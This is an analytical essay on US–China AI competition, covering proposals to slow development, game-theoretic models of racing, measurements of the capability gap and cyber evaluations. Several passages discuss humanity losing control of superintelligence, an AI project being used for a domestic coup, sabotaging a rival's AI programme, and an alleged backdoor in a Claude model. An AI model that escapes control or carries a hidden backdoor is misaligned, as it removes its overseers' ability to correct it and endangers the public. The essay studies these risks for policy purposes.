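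He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when researchers could learn little from the weak models of the time about controlling stronger ones. He thinks today's models are worth studying, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the danger. Under his plan, training would continue, but outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He says these steps need not happen strictly in order, so his plan, unlike Aschenbrenner's, allows talks with China before the lead is decisive.

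Amodei is much closer to Aschenbrenner on China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) summarizes his view that democracies can slow down only by the amount of their lead, because otherwise projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party could pull ahead. Amodei writes that a Chinese lead would "pose grave danger for the United States and the world". He expects those projects to run risks that American companies are carefully preventing, and thinks that if nothing went wrong, China could dominate democracies militarily, for example with AI-driven drones. He therefore wants the democracies' lead to be "as large as possible", and asks Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, prevent smuggling and act against distillation.

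He would like an extra year or two, but if the lead is six or seven months, his own rule allows a slowdown of only that long. The rest has to come from a wider lead or from China slowing down as well. This explains why he writes so much about chip controls in an essay about caution.

But China might slow down without agreeing to. If Chinese companies gain about six months by following American ones, and American companies keep new models to themselves for an extra six months, the Chinese companies have six months' less material to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that such delays would probably preserve the American lead. Limits on development itself, such as a cap on computing power, would shrink the lead but probably not eliminate it, because each step up in capability takes several times more computing power than the last. If each step took ten times more, a country that gave up half its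 chips would lose only about a third of a step.

The better American laboratories protect their work, the less China's progress depends on it, and the less an American slowdown will slow China. Security therefore gives the US a longer lead, but any time the US then gives up for caution comes fully out of that lead.

Beijing did not see the essay as an offer. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry called it "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The state-run Global Times quoted three Chinese researchers who criticised it. One of them, the technology commentator Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei admits he will eventually need China's cooperation while openly trying to hold China back. Another, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese models.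 Trump also disliked the essay. Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, cites Reuters quoting him as saying "Whoever wins AI wins", and he opposes any slowdown.

Xiang's complaint fairly describes the lead-first plan. A leader that wants cooperation later must first spend years doing things the other side regards as hostile. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University told NDTV that if Washington wants cooperation on AI, China would like it to remove export controls and other "containment measures", but the plan calls for more of them. Still, Xi went to Washington less than two weeks after the essay appeared, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel, so the quarrel did not prevent a modest deal.

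### Whether China could trust the terms

These terms are subject to the commitment problem. The leading country promises not to interfere with the other even when nobody can stop it from doing so. It also promises to share benefits over many years, but it can stop sharing them at any time.

The agreed ratio of computing power looks sturdier than a promise, because chips already in Chinese data centres are harder to take back. But how much those chips protect China depends on the algorithms it can run on them. Suppose the deal allows China one chip for every three American ones, while the United States keeps an algorithmic lead worth a factor of ten. China then has one thirtieth of America's effective computing power, which is too little to protect it. If the United States shares its algorithms, the ratio becomes three to one. Aschenbrenner, discussing the Middle East, called that ratio "not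 that great". He thought even a third of the leader's 100 million AI researchers might be enough to invent terrible biological weapons. By his reasoning, then, terms that would make China safe would be dangerous for the United States.

He could reply that China will have no better choice, since a government certain to lose may accept an unreliable promise rather than lose without one. That would explain why China would sign, but not why the leading country would keep the agreement.

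It would be better for the leader to first provide a benefit it cannot take back. China Books Review suggests a small version of this. In exchange for Chinese restraint, Anthropic's engineers would use Mythos to test the software of selected Chinese firms, under strict limits. Those firms would keep their repairs even if relations later soured. The same article proposes a rule for whoever is ahead. When a new model passes an agreed threshold, its owner would give others time to strengthen their defences, and Beijing would promise to do the same if a Chinese model ever took the lead. The Americans would have more reason to keep to this rule if China had a real chance of catching up, so a plan that aims to remove that chance makes the rule less believable.

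### The years before the lead is complete

China could act before the United States offers terms. Bauschard thinks an overwhelming American lead might look to Beijing like a sign that its time to act is running out, and cites a March 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that Chinese leaders might move against Taiwan, attack American interests or disrupt the American effort if they believed American companies were nearing human-level AI.

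Aschenbrenner accepts much of this. He told Patel that people who follow Taiwan regard the late 2020s as the period of greatest danger, partly because the American navy will be at a low point, and he expected human-level AI at about the same time. He also said that the United States should be working on "a Stuxnet for the Chinese project", after the computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme. So his plan would interfere with China's project while America builds its lead. If Chinese officials found such a worm in their data centres, they would find a later promise of non-interference hard to believe.

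The offer is meant to prevent a desperate last move by China. If the United States makes the offer early, before its lead is complete, China may turn it down because it still believes it can win. The United States would have to judge, from outside, when China has lost hope of winning but is not yet desperate.

China also has milder ways to respond, and it has already used them. It controls much of the world's supply of rare earths, the metals used in precision-guided missiles and drones. NDTV reported that since 2024 Xi has used this control to make Trump retreat from three-digit tariffs, and has also blocked a rule that would have put many more Chinese companies under American sanctions. The main obstacle to building a lead may therefore be a trade dispute that stops Washington halfway, well before anyone considers bombing a data centre.

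### A lead that never becomes clear

The plan can't proceed until both sides can see who has won, and that moment may not come. Bauschard asks what the lead would be in. The United States might have the best model while China has more AI at work in its factories and better robots. A Chinese company might also release a stronger model a month later.

Negotiating from a lead has had one rough test. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, when the United States had what NDTV calls a comfortable lead, and the talks produced no significant results. Aschenbrenner could fairly reply that nobody in Beijing then thought American models would soon be decisive. But a lead only frightens a rival that believes in the technology, and by his own account that belief would also make China mobilise and start to catch up.

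He says little about what to do if the lead stays small. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* (2026), propose a more cautious version that does not depend on China giving up. They would extend the American lead to gain time and bargaining power, and meanwhile develop verification technology that would let governments make agreements without trusting each other. The United States would then still have something to negotiate with if its lead never became decisive.

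Any version of this proposal needs Washington to pursue the lead steadily for years, and it has not done so. The Trump administration kept its controls on the most advanced chips but was open to selling China Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip one step below them. Beijing avoided the H200 to develop its own industry. In December 2026, Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* still described American policy as hesitating between technology deals with China and strict enforcement of the controls, and said a middle path was more likely.

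## The argument for agreeing before either side is ahead

Writers who favor an early agreement accept much of Aschenbrenner's picture. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive advantage, enough to defeat a nuclear deterrent. They also assume that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. They don't argue for either assumption, but conclude that if both are true, no sensible government would want to race.

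The title of Katzke and Futerman's paper alludes to calls for an American crash programme like the wartime Manhattan Project. In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the best humans at every kind of mental work. Katzke and Futerman do not object to the United States keeping a general lead in technology. They also expect arms control for AI as a whole to fail, because armies and businesses use much the same systems. They want an agreement that covers only projects aimed at superintelligence.

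### What the winner would have to survive

The first danger is war. A government that expects superintelligence to neutralise its nuclear deterrent will see a rival's project as a threat to its own existence. Katzke and Futerman think it might risk a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, by hacking or with conventional weapons, and hope that the war does not escalate.

Aschenbrenner expects such attacks too, but he thinks a big enough lead would let the United States deal with them. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid an attack, and none of them helps the case for racing. China might not grasp what superintelligence could do, but then it isn't racing, and the United States doesn't need to race either. The United States might hide its project, but the construction, power use and movements of researchers would probably reveal it. Or China might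 think its own chances of winning are good enough that it needn't attack. That requires a close race, which would leave the United States no spare time for safety, one of the main reasons for wanting a lead.

Their argument is also a problem for the first step of Aschenbrenner's plan, protecting the laboratories. As long as Chinese spies can copy American research, China can keep up without a war. If the United States shuts the spies out, China loses that option and an attack becomes more attractive. Very tight security would also tend to concentrate the project in a few places, making it easier to attack. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which the countries that were behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict, though players in a war game don't face the losses of a real war.

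Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that anyone who believes AI could give one side a decisive advantage should worry about it more. A system that could defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. It would also have to outclass the rival's newest AI, which probably requires extremely fast progress, and the faster progress is, the less time methods of control have to keep up. So the conditions in which a three-month lead could be decisive are also those in which the leading country is most likely to lose control of its own AI.

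The last danger is a coup at home. Whoever ran the project, perhaps one company or one part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over the rest of the country and could use it to seize power. This should trouble anyone who wants America to win for the sake of democracy. But it might not restrain a government, because the people who decide whether to race may expect to hold that power themselves.

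### Two versions of the same choice

Someone could accept all of this and still expect a race. Each country might do better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both end up worse off than if both had held back. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) use it in *Against racing to AGI* to describe the view they oppose. The table shows their numbers with the countries' names filled in, and the American payoff comes first in each cell.

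| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same reasoning applies to China. A promise to hold back would not be stable unless something, such as a punishment, changed the payoffs.

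Katzke and Futerman think that the dangers of a race turn the choice into a trust dilemma, which has a different pattern:

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here the United States wants to do whatever China does. If China holds back, the United States gets a payoff of 10 by also holding back and only 2 by racing alone. If China races, the United States would rather race than be left behind. Joint restraint and a race are both stable, and which one happens depends on what each government expects the other to do.

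Neither government has to be certain that the other will hold back. With these payoffs, the United States should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that China will too. This is why Katzke and Futerman say verification could be far from perfect and still be good enough. But the threshold is this low because of the 10 in the payoffs, which is only an illustration.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum show where such numbers might come from by changing the prisoner's dilemma in three steps. They first cut the payoff of a race between the two countries from 2 to 1 to account for its risks. They list five kinds of catastrophe, including preventive war and the misuse of AI that works as intended, and point out that solving alignment would remove only one of them. They also note that a race leaves less time for alignment. If development goes twice as fast, researchers have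 half as long to work with each generation of AI before a stronger one replaces it. A safety test is also of little use if the race keeps everyone from stopping when a system fails it.

Next they cut the payoff of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not gain a decisive advantage. It might need to be, say, fifteen levels of capability ahead rather than one. They say racing is then no longer the dominant strategy, but that is true only in a strict sense. Racing now does as well as holding back against a restrained rival and still does better against a racing one, so a cautious government would race.

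Only the third step produces a trust dilemma. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum raise the payoff of joint restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation and deterrence would reduce the risks. A sceptic will attack this step because it assumes that cooperation would work. With their final numbers, the United States needs to believe there is more than a one-in-three chance that China will hold back before it does the same. That threshold is three times the one from Katzke and Futerman's table. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn readers to look only at the order of the payoffs, which shows that a stable agreement is possible but not how much trust it needs.

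A bigger worry is that a country could gain by cheating alone. If it secretly kept working while its rival stood still, it would have time to test carefully and could perhaps end up with a superintelligence that it controls. If leaders believed that, the prisoner's dilemma would return. But the cheating country would still have to hurry, because it must finish before the other side notices and responds. Better verification would leave it less time and make it more likely to lose control of what it builds.

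### Losing by winning

The physicist Max Tegmark sees a race as even worse. Responding to the commission's proposal in *Max Tegmark on AGI Manhattan Project* (2024), he called an AGI race a "suicide race". The winner of an ordinary arms race ends up better off than the loser, but in his view both sides would lose an AGI race as soon as either built AGI, because nobody knows how to control it.

If this is right, joint restraint might be worth 10 to each country and every other outcome 0. A country would gain nothing by racing, even if it knew its rival was cheating, because finishing first would be as bad as finishing second. Fear of the other side would be a reason to try to stop the cheating, but not to break out of the deal. An agreement would be more stable than in the trust dilemma, provided both governments believed these were the payoffs. To believe that, they would have to think that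 losing control is close to certain, which Katzke and Futerman's argument does not require.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also don't think it is certain, and they are more cautious about war. Their three risks are that a rival overtakes you, that the race leads to war, and that humanity loses control of AI. The first is easy to forget in Washington: at most one country can win, and it might not be the United States. Rendall et al. doubt that either country would attack a nuclear-armed rival over what looks like harmless computing, especially while most officials regard superintelligence as science fiction. They think an attack is much more likely once an intelligence explosion is visibly under way.

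Advocates of an early agreement worry more about confusion over which side is stronger. Because AI capability is so hard to measure, both governments may enter a crisis expecting to win it. A country that feared losing its nuclear weapons to a first strike might also hand launch decisions to machines. Advocates cite the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent. Writers who favor building a lead first could point out that these dangers are worst when the gap is small or unclear. But building a lead takes years, and the confusion would last throughout that time.

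Rendall and colleagues object that Aschenbrenner's lead-first plan assumes the United States would use its lead to make AI safe. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has promised "global AI dominance" but said little about alignment.

They also doubt that a race to superintelligence has begun. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that the claim that China is in such a race comes almost entirely from people and companies associated with the United States. Washington has also loosened its chip controls more than once, which a government wouldn't do if it thought its survival depended on the outcome. If they are right, acting as if China were racing might start the race. In a prisoner's dilemma this would do little harm, because China would race anyway. In a trust dilemma, China might be willing to hold back, but export controls, secrecy and talk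 of dominance could persuade it that doing so is too risky.

### Terms that equals can accept

Neither Katzke and Futerman nor the other authors say how large the gap should be when the two countries sign, but their arguments suggest a reason to sign while it is small. Suppose, for example, that a treaty limits the computing power of any single training run. Country A's largest run uses 8 units and country B's uses 7. They could set the limit at 7, set it at 8, or freeze each country where it is, and the choice would hardly matter.

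Now suppose that A's largest run uses 40 units and B's still uses 7. A limit of 7 would force A to give up most of what it can do. A limit of 40 would make A wait while B catches up. Freezing each country in place would leave B with less than a fifth of A's computing power for as long as the treaty lasted. Each option gives one side a good reason to refuse. B might still accept the freeze if it expected to fall even further behind, as McGuire thinks China might, but it would have reason to leave as soon as its position improved.

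Countries that are nearly level also have less to lose if the other side breaks its promise. A country one unit behind can restart its own programme and stay close behind the country that cheated, while one 33 units behind depends on the leader's goodwill. As long as neither government knows who would win, both also have some reason to want rules that protect the loser.

An attack may also be least likely in a close race, since neither side is desperate. This follows from the third of Katzke and Futerman's escapes, in which China doesn't attack because it thinks it can win. That escape left no time for safety, but an agreement would provide that time. So both countries badly need a deal at the same time that the laggard is calmest.

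Waiting is also risky for the United States, because if it refuses equal terms now and China overtakes it, China will be the one offering terms.

This argument is hard to apply because the United States and China are close on some measures and far apart on others. 80,000 Hours estimates that America has about 16 times as much computing power as China, although its best models are only about half a year ahead. An equal limit on the total number of chips would remove nearly all of America's advantage. An equal limit on what models can do would look fairer, but it would leave America with about 16 times the hardware if the deal broke down. Each government will presumably propose the limit that favors it.

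Equal terms are easiest to set if both countries agree to stop short of superintelligence, because neither has it and neither would have to dismantle anything. But Aschenbrenner thinks such an agreement would be very easy to break, because it sets the limit at zero.

### What Chinese writers object to

Chinese complaints about American proposals are mostly about the export controls that come with them, as the reaction to Amodei's essay showed.

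Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security institute at Tsinghua University, wrote *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026) three weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. Xiao thinks the United States wants to talk about shared dangers while treating China's most advanced AI as a strategic threat to be met with sanctions and export controls. Xiao asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or restrictions just before a round of talks.

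One episode that Xiao describes counts against the hope that equals will bargain, because a smaller gap made the Americans more anxious to widen it. In the summer of 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released a model called Kimi K3, and Silicon Valley was shocked at how close it came to the best American models. American officials argued over whether Chinese companies had copied American models, and Bessent floated sanctions against them, rather than offering equal limits. China's commerce ministry called the idea a double standard and "AI hegemonism". Around the same time, a Chinese state database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using Claude.

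Xiao also criticises Beijing for asking for technical talks without saying publicly what it wants from them, which has let the Americans shape much of the agenda. The nearest thing to a Chinese position is Xi's speech in Shanghai in July. He called for laws, monitoring and early warning systems, and said that AI must always remain under human control. A limit on capability would be compatible with this, but he didn't propose one.

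Xiao's own suggestions are modest too, and include emergency contact points between agencies, voluntary lists of cyber activities that both sides would rule out, and a technical working group that meets regularly. None of them would limit how capable either country's AI becomes. So there is decent evidence that Chinese officials and scholars resent being asked for restraint by a country that is trying to hold China back, but it is much less clear whether Beijing would accept equal limits. Xiao says Chinese company leaders have also begun to talk openly about AGI, so the claim that China isn't racing may not stay true for long.

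### The fear has to be strong, and each side has to know it

People who want a lead first can reply that a trust dilemma exists only if both governments fear a race more than they want to win it. Katzke and Futerman give an example that supports this reply. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence and estimates a 10 percent chance of losing control of it. It also estimates a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence if the United States holds back, and it considers Chinese dominance no better than losing control. The United States will go ahead, because that is the smaller risk. For restraint to make sense, it would have to be more than 90 percent sure that China was holding back too. That is far from one chance in nine and would require very good verification.

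Governments have taken this sort of risk before. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control if the alternative were falling behind. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, argues that both governments are already in a "suicide region", where they know the technology is unsafe but are more afraid of the other side getting it first.

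Even a strong fear of losing control of AI isn't enough to prevent a race if neither side believes the other shares it. Suppose leaders in both countries have this fear, but the Americans dismiss Xi's talk of human control as propaganda, and the Chinese take Trump at his word when he says that whoever wins AI wins. Each side will then race because it expects the other to. It is hard to say that the fear is even strong at the moment, at least in the White House, since Trump opposes any slowdown.

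The most dangerous leader may be one who thinks superintelligence would be powerful but not hard to control, because he is back in the prisoner's dilemma. A leader who thinks superintelligence is fantasy has no reason to race, and Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to one who thinks it would be both powerful and hard to control. Aschenbrenner is close to the first view, because he takes the danger seriously but is optimistic about solving it. Much of his disagreement with Katzke and Futerman is therefore about how likely each disaster is, which game theory can't settle.

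A government can make its fear easier for its rival to see, though. Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States share its alignment research even without a deal, because no country gains if its rival loses control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, the locks that prevent unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Sharing alignment research would make an accident less likely and show Beijing that the Americans take the risk seriously. But the Soviet Union could use the idea of the locks without trusting Washington about anything else, while a halt would require much more trust from both governments.

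## How far apart the two countries are, and whether months could be decisive

Most comparisons from 2026 put China's best AI models four to eight months behind America's. That gap is well short of the 18 to 24 months McGuire wants, and not much more than the three months Aschenbrenner thinks could be decisive.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, compared American and Chinese models from 2023 to about the end of 2025. Its Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score and adjusts for their difficulty. Every model at the top of the index in that period was American. Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, and the gap ranged from four to fourteen months.

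In Epoch's *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, Edwards and Emberson (2026) found that the best open models, whose weights anyone can download, lagged closed models, which stay on their developers' servers, by an average of four months between January and late May 2026. This figure compares open models with closed ones, though people often read it as a figure for China because many of the strongest open models are Chinese. Alibaba keeps its Qwen3-Max closed, and OpenAI has released an open model. If China's best model is closed, the open-weight figure makes China look further behind than it is.

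The four-month estimate also depends on a generous test, and the same data can also give six or seven months. Edwards and Emberson resampled the benchmark results and counted an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if it did better in at least 5 percent of the samples. If they had required the open model to have the higher score outright, the lag would have been six months. The gap in scores averaged 8 points. Epoch AI finds that the leading score has been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is equal to almost seven months of progress.

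The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results implied a gap of about two months. DeepSeek had chosen which benchmarks to report, whereas CAISI fixed its list in advance and included tests whose questions are not public, so that developers can't train for them. DeepSeek's model came within a few points of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in competition mathematics, but on a private test of rewriting a program in another programming language, it scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

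Public benchmarks seem to understate the gap between open and closed models in general. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post by the team behind the WeirdML benchmark, found that they understate it by almost a factor of two. The post adds that private testers often run Chinese models through outside providers, which may make the models perform worse than they should.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* concluded instead that the gap between the two countries has "effectively closed". Its main evidence is Arena, a leaderboard that ranks models by people's votes on their answers. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, a difference of 2.7 percent. That percentage means very little because Arena's scale, like chess ratings, has no natural zero. If Arena added 1,000 points to every model's score, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent,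 even though voters' preferences would be the same. On a chess scale, a 39-point lead means that voters prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time.

That contest is close, but it measures which answers people prefer, and a model can please voters without being much good at research or hacking. Stanford HAI also reports an analysis suggesting that companies can climb the leaderboard by adapting their models to it. On CAISI's scale, which measures success at solving tasks, GPT-5.5 scored about 460 points higher than DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gap means that if DeepSeek's model has a 50% chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 should have a more than 90% chance.

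### The gap in hacking

Cyber capability is worth measuring separately because Aschenbrenner's quickest route to victory depends on it. In July 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which covers DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. The two performed about as well as closed models from four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, open models had lagged by six to ten months.

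GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short hacking tasks and nearly seven behind on a simulated attack on a company's network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other capabilities from these tests, and says they don't predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also found a four-month gap in hacking, but a larger one in overall capabilities, where GLM-5.2 matched the six-month-older GPT-5.2.

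Kimi K3, the model that shocked Silicon Valley that summer, did not repeat those jumps. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested it on 41 known flaws in the software that runs code in the Chrome browser. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in, while the strongest American models did so for about 20 of the flaws. In the simulated network, it reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the American models reached step 28.5. Still, it beat GLM-5.2 on both tests and completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary.

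The latest figure, from October, is on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page, which puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities. That is at the upper end of UK AISI's range, but Epoch uses a different index, so the figure is weak evidence that the gap has started to widen again.

### Looking back and looking ahead

Nearly all of these figures measure how long ago the leader had the capabilities the laggard has now. Shortly after Kimi K3 appeared, the pseudonymous commentator scaling01 (2026) pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that one can also ask how long the laggard will take to reach the leader's current level.

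Kimi K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. scaling01 expected Moonshot and Z.ai to match Mythos Preview 8.6 to 8.8 months after Anthropic announced it, and the trend for China as a whole gave 11 months. The forecasts have wide margins and rely on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 had to convert from Anthropic's own index.

The forward-looking gap matters more for a treaty because it is the time the leader has before its rival can match it. The backward-looking gap also doesn't reflect a sudden jump by the leader. If American companies made a year's progress tomorrow, China's best model would still be level with an American model from about five months ago, so the backward-looking gap would still be about five months.

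The choice of index can change whether China is forecast to overtake the US. scaling01's trend lines show China 2.9 months behind on a popular index by the company Artificial Analysis, and ahead by late 2027. On Epoch's index, the gap is about six months and China never catches up. scaling01 trusts Epoch's index more because Artificial Analysis gives over half its index's weight to tests of AI agents and short coding problems.

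None of the measures includes models that companies keep to themselves. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Edwards and Emberson say their figure probably understates the gap whenever closed laboratories are holding back something better. Chinese companies could be holding models back too, and a secret government project in either country would also be missing from these comparisons. The measures therefore leave out models that a government would need to know about when deciding whether to trust its rival.

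### Chips and copies

80,000 Hours estimates that America has 16 times as much computing power as China, counting all the chips in each country. For individual models, Epoch AI (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computation to train GPT-5 as the Chinese company Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148 to GPT-5's 150. xAI's Grok 4 took roughly 86 times as much computation to train as Kimi K2.5 and scored slightly lower. Epoch labels its figures for the two American models speculative. Even if they are several times too high, Moonshot needed far less computation to reach a similar score a few months later. Distillation probably explains part of this.

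Chips would matter more if AI did the research, because they would determine how many AI researchers a country could run at once and how many experiments those researchers could do. Delaney notes in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that China might be unable to compete for this reason even if it had the same models as the United States. Cheaper models would offset some of the disadvantage. UK AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and estimated 28 cents for DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tasks that both could solve reliably. Prices can differ a lot from costs, but if they are at all close here, a Chinese chip can do considerably more work than a simple count of chips suggests.

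### How a head start grows

The gap between the US and China has been fairly steady so far. Some fear it will grow once AI takes over AI research, because the leader will reach that point first.

Suppose the leader automates its research four months before the laggard does, and the leader's progress then becomes *k* times faster. Over those four months, the laggard continues at the old pace and reaches the point where the leader automated. The leader meanwhile makes progress that would have taken 4*k* months at the old pace, so the laggard is 4*k* months behind by that measure when it automates its own research.

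Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. To show how large each gap is, the right-hand column lists models that are older than Claude Fable 5 by roughly the number of months in the middle column.

| *k* | Lead when the laggard follows | As far apart as Fable 5 and |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 months | Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) |
| 1.5 | 6 months | GPT-5.2 (December 2025) |
| 5 | 20 months | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) |
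| 10 | 40 months | GPT-4 (March 2023) |

The last row is close to Aschenbrenner's scenario of a decade of research in one year. An eight-month head start, as in CAISI's estimate for DeepSeek, would double every lead in the middle column.

If the laggard then speeds up by the same factor, the lead stays at 4*k* months of old-pace progress, which is still four months on the calendar. But the laggard may not speed up as much, because it has fewer chips. If the leader moves five times as fast as before and the laggard only twice as fast, the lead is 20 months of old-pace progress when the laggard speeds up. It then grows by three more every month, reaching 56 a year later.

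The calculation also assumes that automation arrives all at once. If the leader instead sped up gradually, reaching five times the old pace after two years, and the laggard did the same four months later, the lead would be a little under 11 months after one year but would still eventually reach 20. A gradual start gives the laggard more time to see what is happening.

The four months should be the gap in the ability to do AI research, which a general index doesn't measure. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 is level with Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI experiments run faster. But on CAISI's private test of rewriting programs, GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Mythos Preview scored 80 percent. The first result suggests that China could start almost level, and the second that it is far behind.

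### Whether AI is already speeding up research

Epoch AI finds that the leading score on its index has risen along a straight line since September 2024. If AI were already making research much faster, the line should be curving upward. The score has risen faster than it did before that date, but the change coincided with the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering. So up to about the summer of 2026, the index shows no sign of a *k* much above 1.

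Amodei's claim that progress has sped up since then is too recent for this trend to refute. Results from his company, Anthropic, offer some support for it. scaling01 estimates that Anthropic's best scores have been rising by 25 points a year, or 18 without Mythos Preview, compared with 14 for the frontier as a whole. If Claude's help to Anthropic's researchers explained all of the difference, *k* would be between 1.3 and 1.8, whereas Aschenbrenner needs it to be nearer 10. Claude's help probably doesn't explain all of the difference, since Mythos Preview may just be a much larger model.

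He could reply that this is to be expected before automation is complete. If AI does half of the work instantly and people do the other half as slowly as before, the project goes only twice as fast. If AI does nine tenths of the work, it goes ten times as fast. Most of the gain comes at the end, so *k* could be small today and still become large later.

But some of the remaining work may be waiting for experiments. Researchers have to train models to find out whether an idea is any good, and even a clever AI has to wait for the chips to finish. If these experiments take a third of the time and nobody can shorten them, research can never go more than three times as fast, no matter how brilliant the AI is. A four-month head start would then grow to at most twelve months. A better AI researcher might, however, need fewer or smaller experiments, which would raise the limit. How much experiments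 limit the speed of research is probably the biggest uncertainty in the argument about small leads, and recent progress can't settle it because no laboratory has fully automated its research.

### From a lead in AI to a lead in war

Even if the lead grows, it still has to become military superiority over a country with nuclear weapons, and by Aschenbrenner's own numbers, that would be harder than he suggests. In Situational Awareness, he predicts a century of military progress in under a decade, which is a little over ten times the normal pace. At ten times the normal pace, a country with a four-month lead would be just over three years ahead in military technology. The coalition that defeated Iraq in the Gulf War was 20 to 30 years ahead. Gaining 20 years in four months would require military progress at 60 times the normal pace. The Gulf War therefore supports his claim about a lead of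 two or three years, but not his claim about a lead of months.

The coalition's advantage also came from equipment its soldiers already had, such as guided bombs, stealth aircraft, and tank sights that worked at night and in dust storms. Engineers had spent years testing this equipment, factories had built it, and crews had learned to use it. Aschenbrenner concedes that there may be "many frictions that could slow things down", but argues that a billion superintelligent scientists would get a lot done anyway. He expects robot factories to multiply quickly, but people would have to build the first ones in the ordinary way, and new weapons would still need testing in the physical world.

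If both countries need eighteen months to turn a design into a working arsenal, a country with a four-month lead still has its weapons four months before the other. But the laggard can use the eighteen months the leader spends building to notice the factories, disperse its own missile launchers, or attack.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest part. Aschenbrenner bases his hopes for missile defence partly on an Iranian attack on Israel in which the defenders intercepted 99 percent of some 300 missiles. If those missiles had carried nuclear warheads, there would still have been three nuclear explosions. He would say that superintelligence could do much better, with thousands of interceptors for every missile, but building that many again requires the factories.

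Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, has collected the strongest arguments for and against a decisive advantage, without endorsing all of them. His case against such an advantage is that even an early superintelligence would struggle to neutralise a nuclear arsenal before the other country noticed. A country can protect its nuclear command systems from hacking by disconnecting them from outside networks. Tiny drones might block some launchers, but probably not all, and dozens of warheads could survive.

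A lead of months could still be decisive. Delaney points out that chips and algorithms have a great deal of room to improve, so an intelligence explosion could go very far. The leader could also use its advantage to interfere with the rival's AI development. This interference is the most plausible way for a short lead to become decisive, because the leader doesn't need new factories to hack its rival's data centres. It would also break the assumption that the laggard automates its research four months after the leader. If sabotage delays the laggard by a year, the lead has another year to grow. American models have recently been well ahead at hacking. But China would still have its nuclear weapons, and it might threaten to use them if its data centres were attacked.

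Delaney also distinguishes a decisive advantage from an overwhelming one, which would let a country achieve its aims with almost no harm to itself. The United States might be able to defeat China and still decide against it because of the risk to American cities or the loss of trade. If the danger to its cities holds it back, China can still deter an attack, and a secret sprint has gained the United States little.

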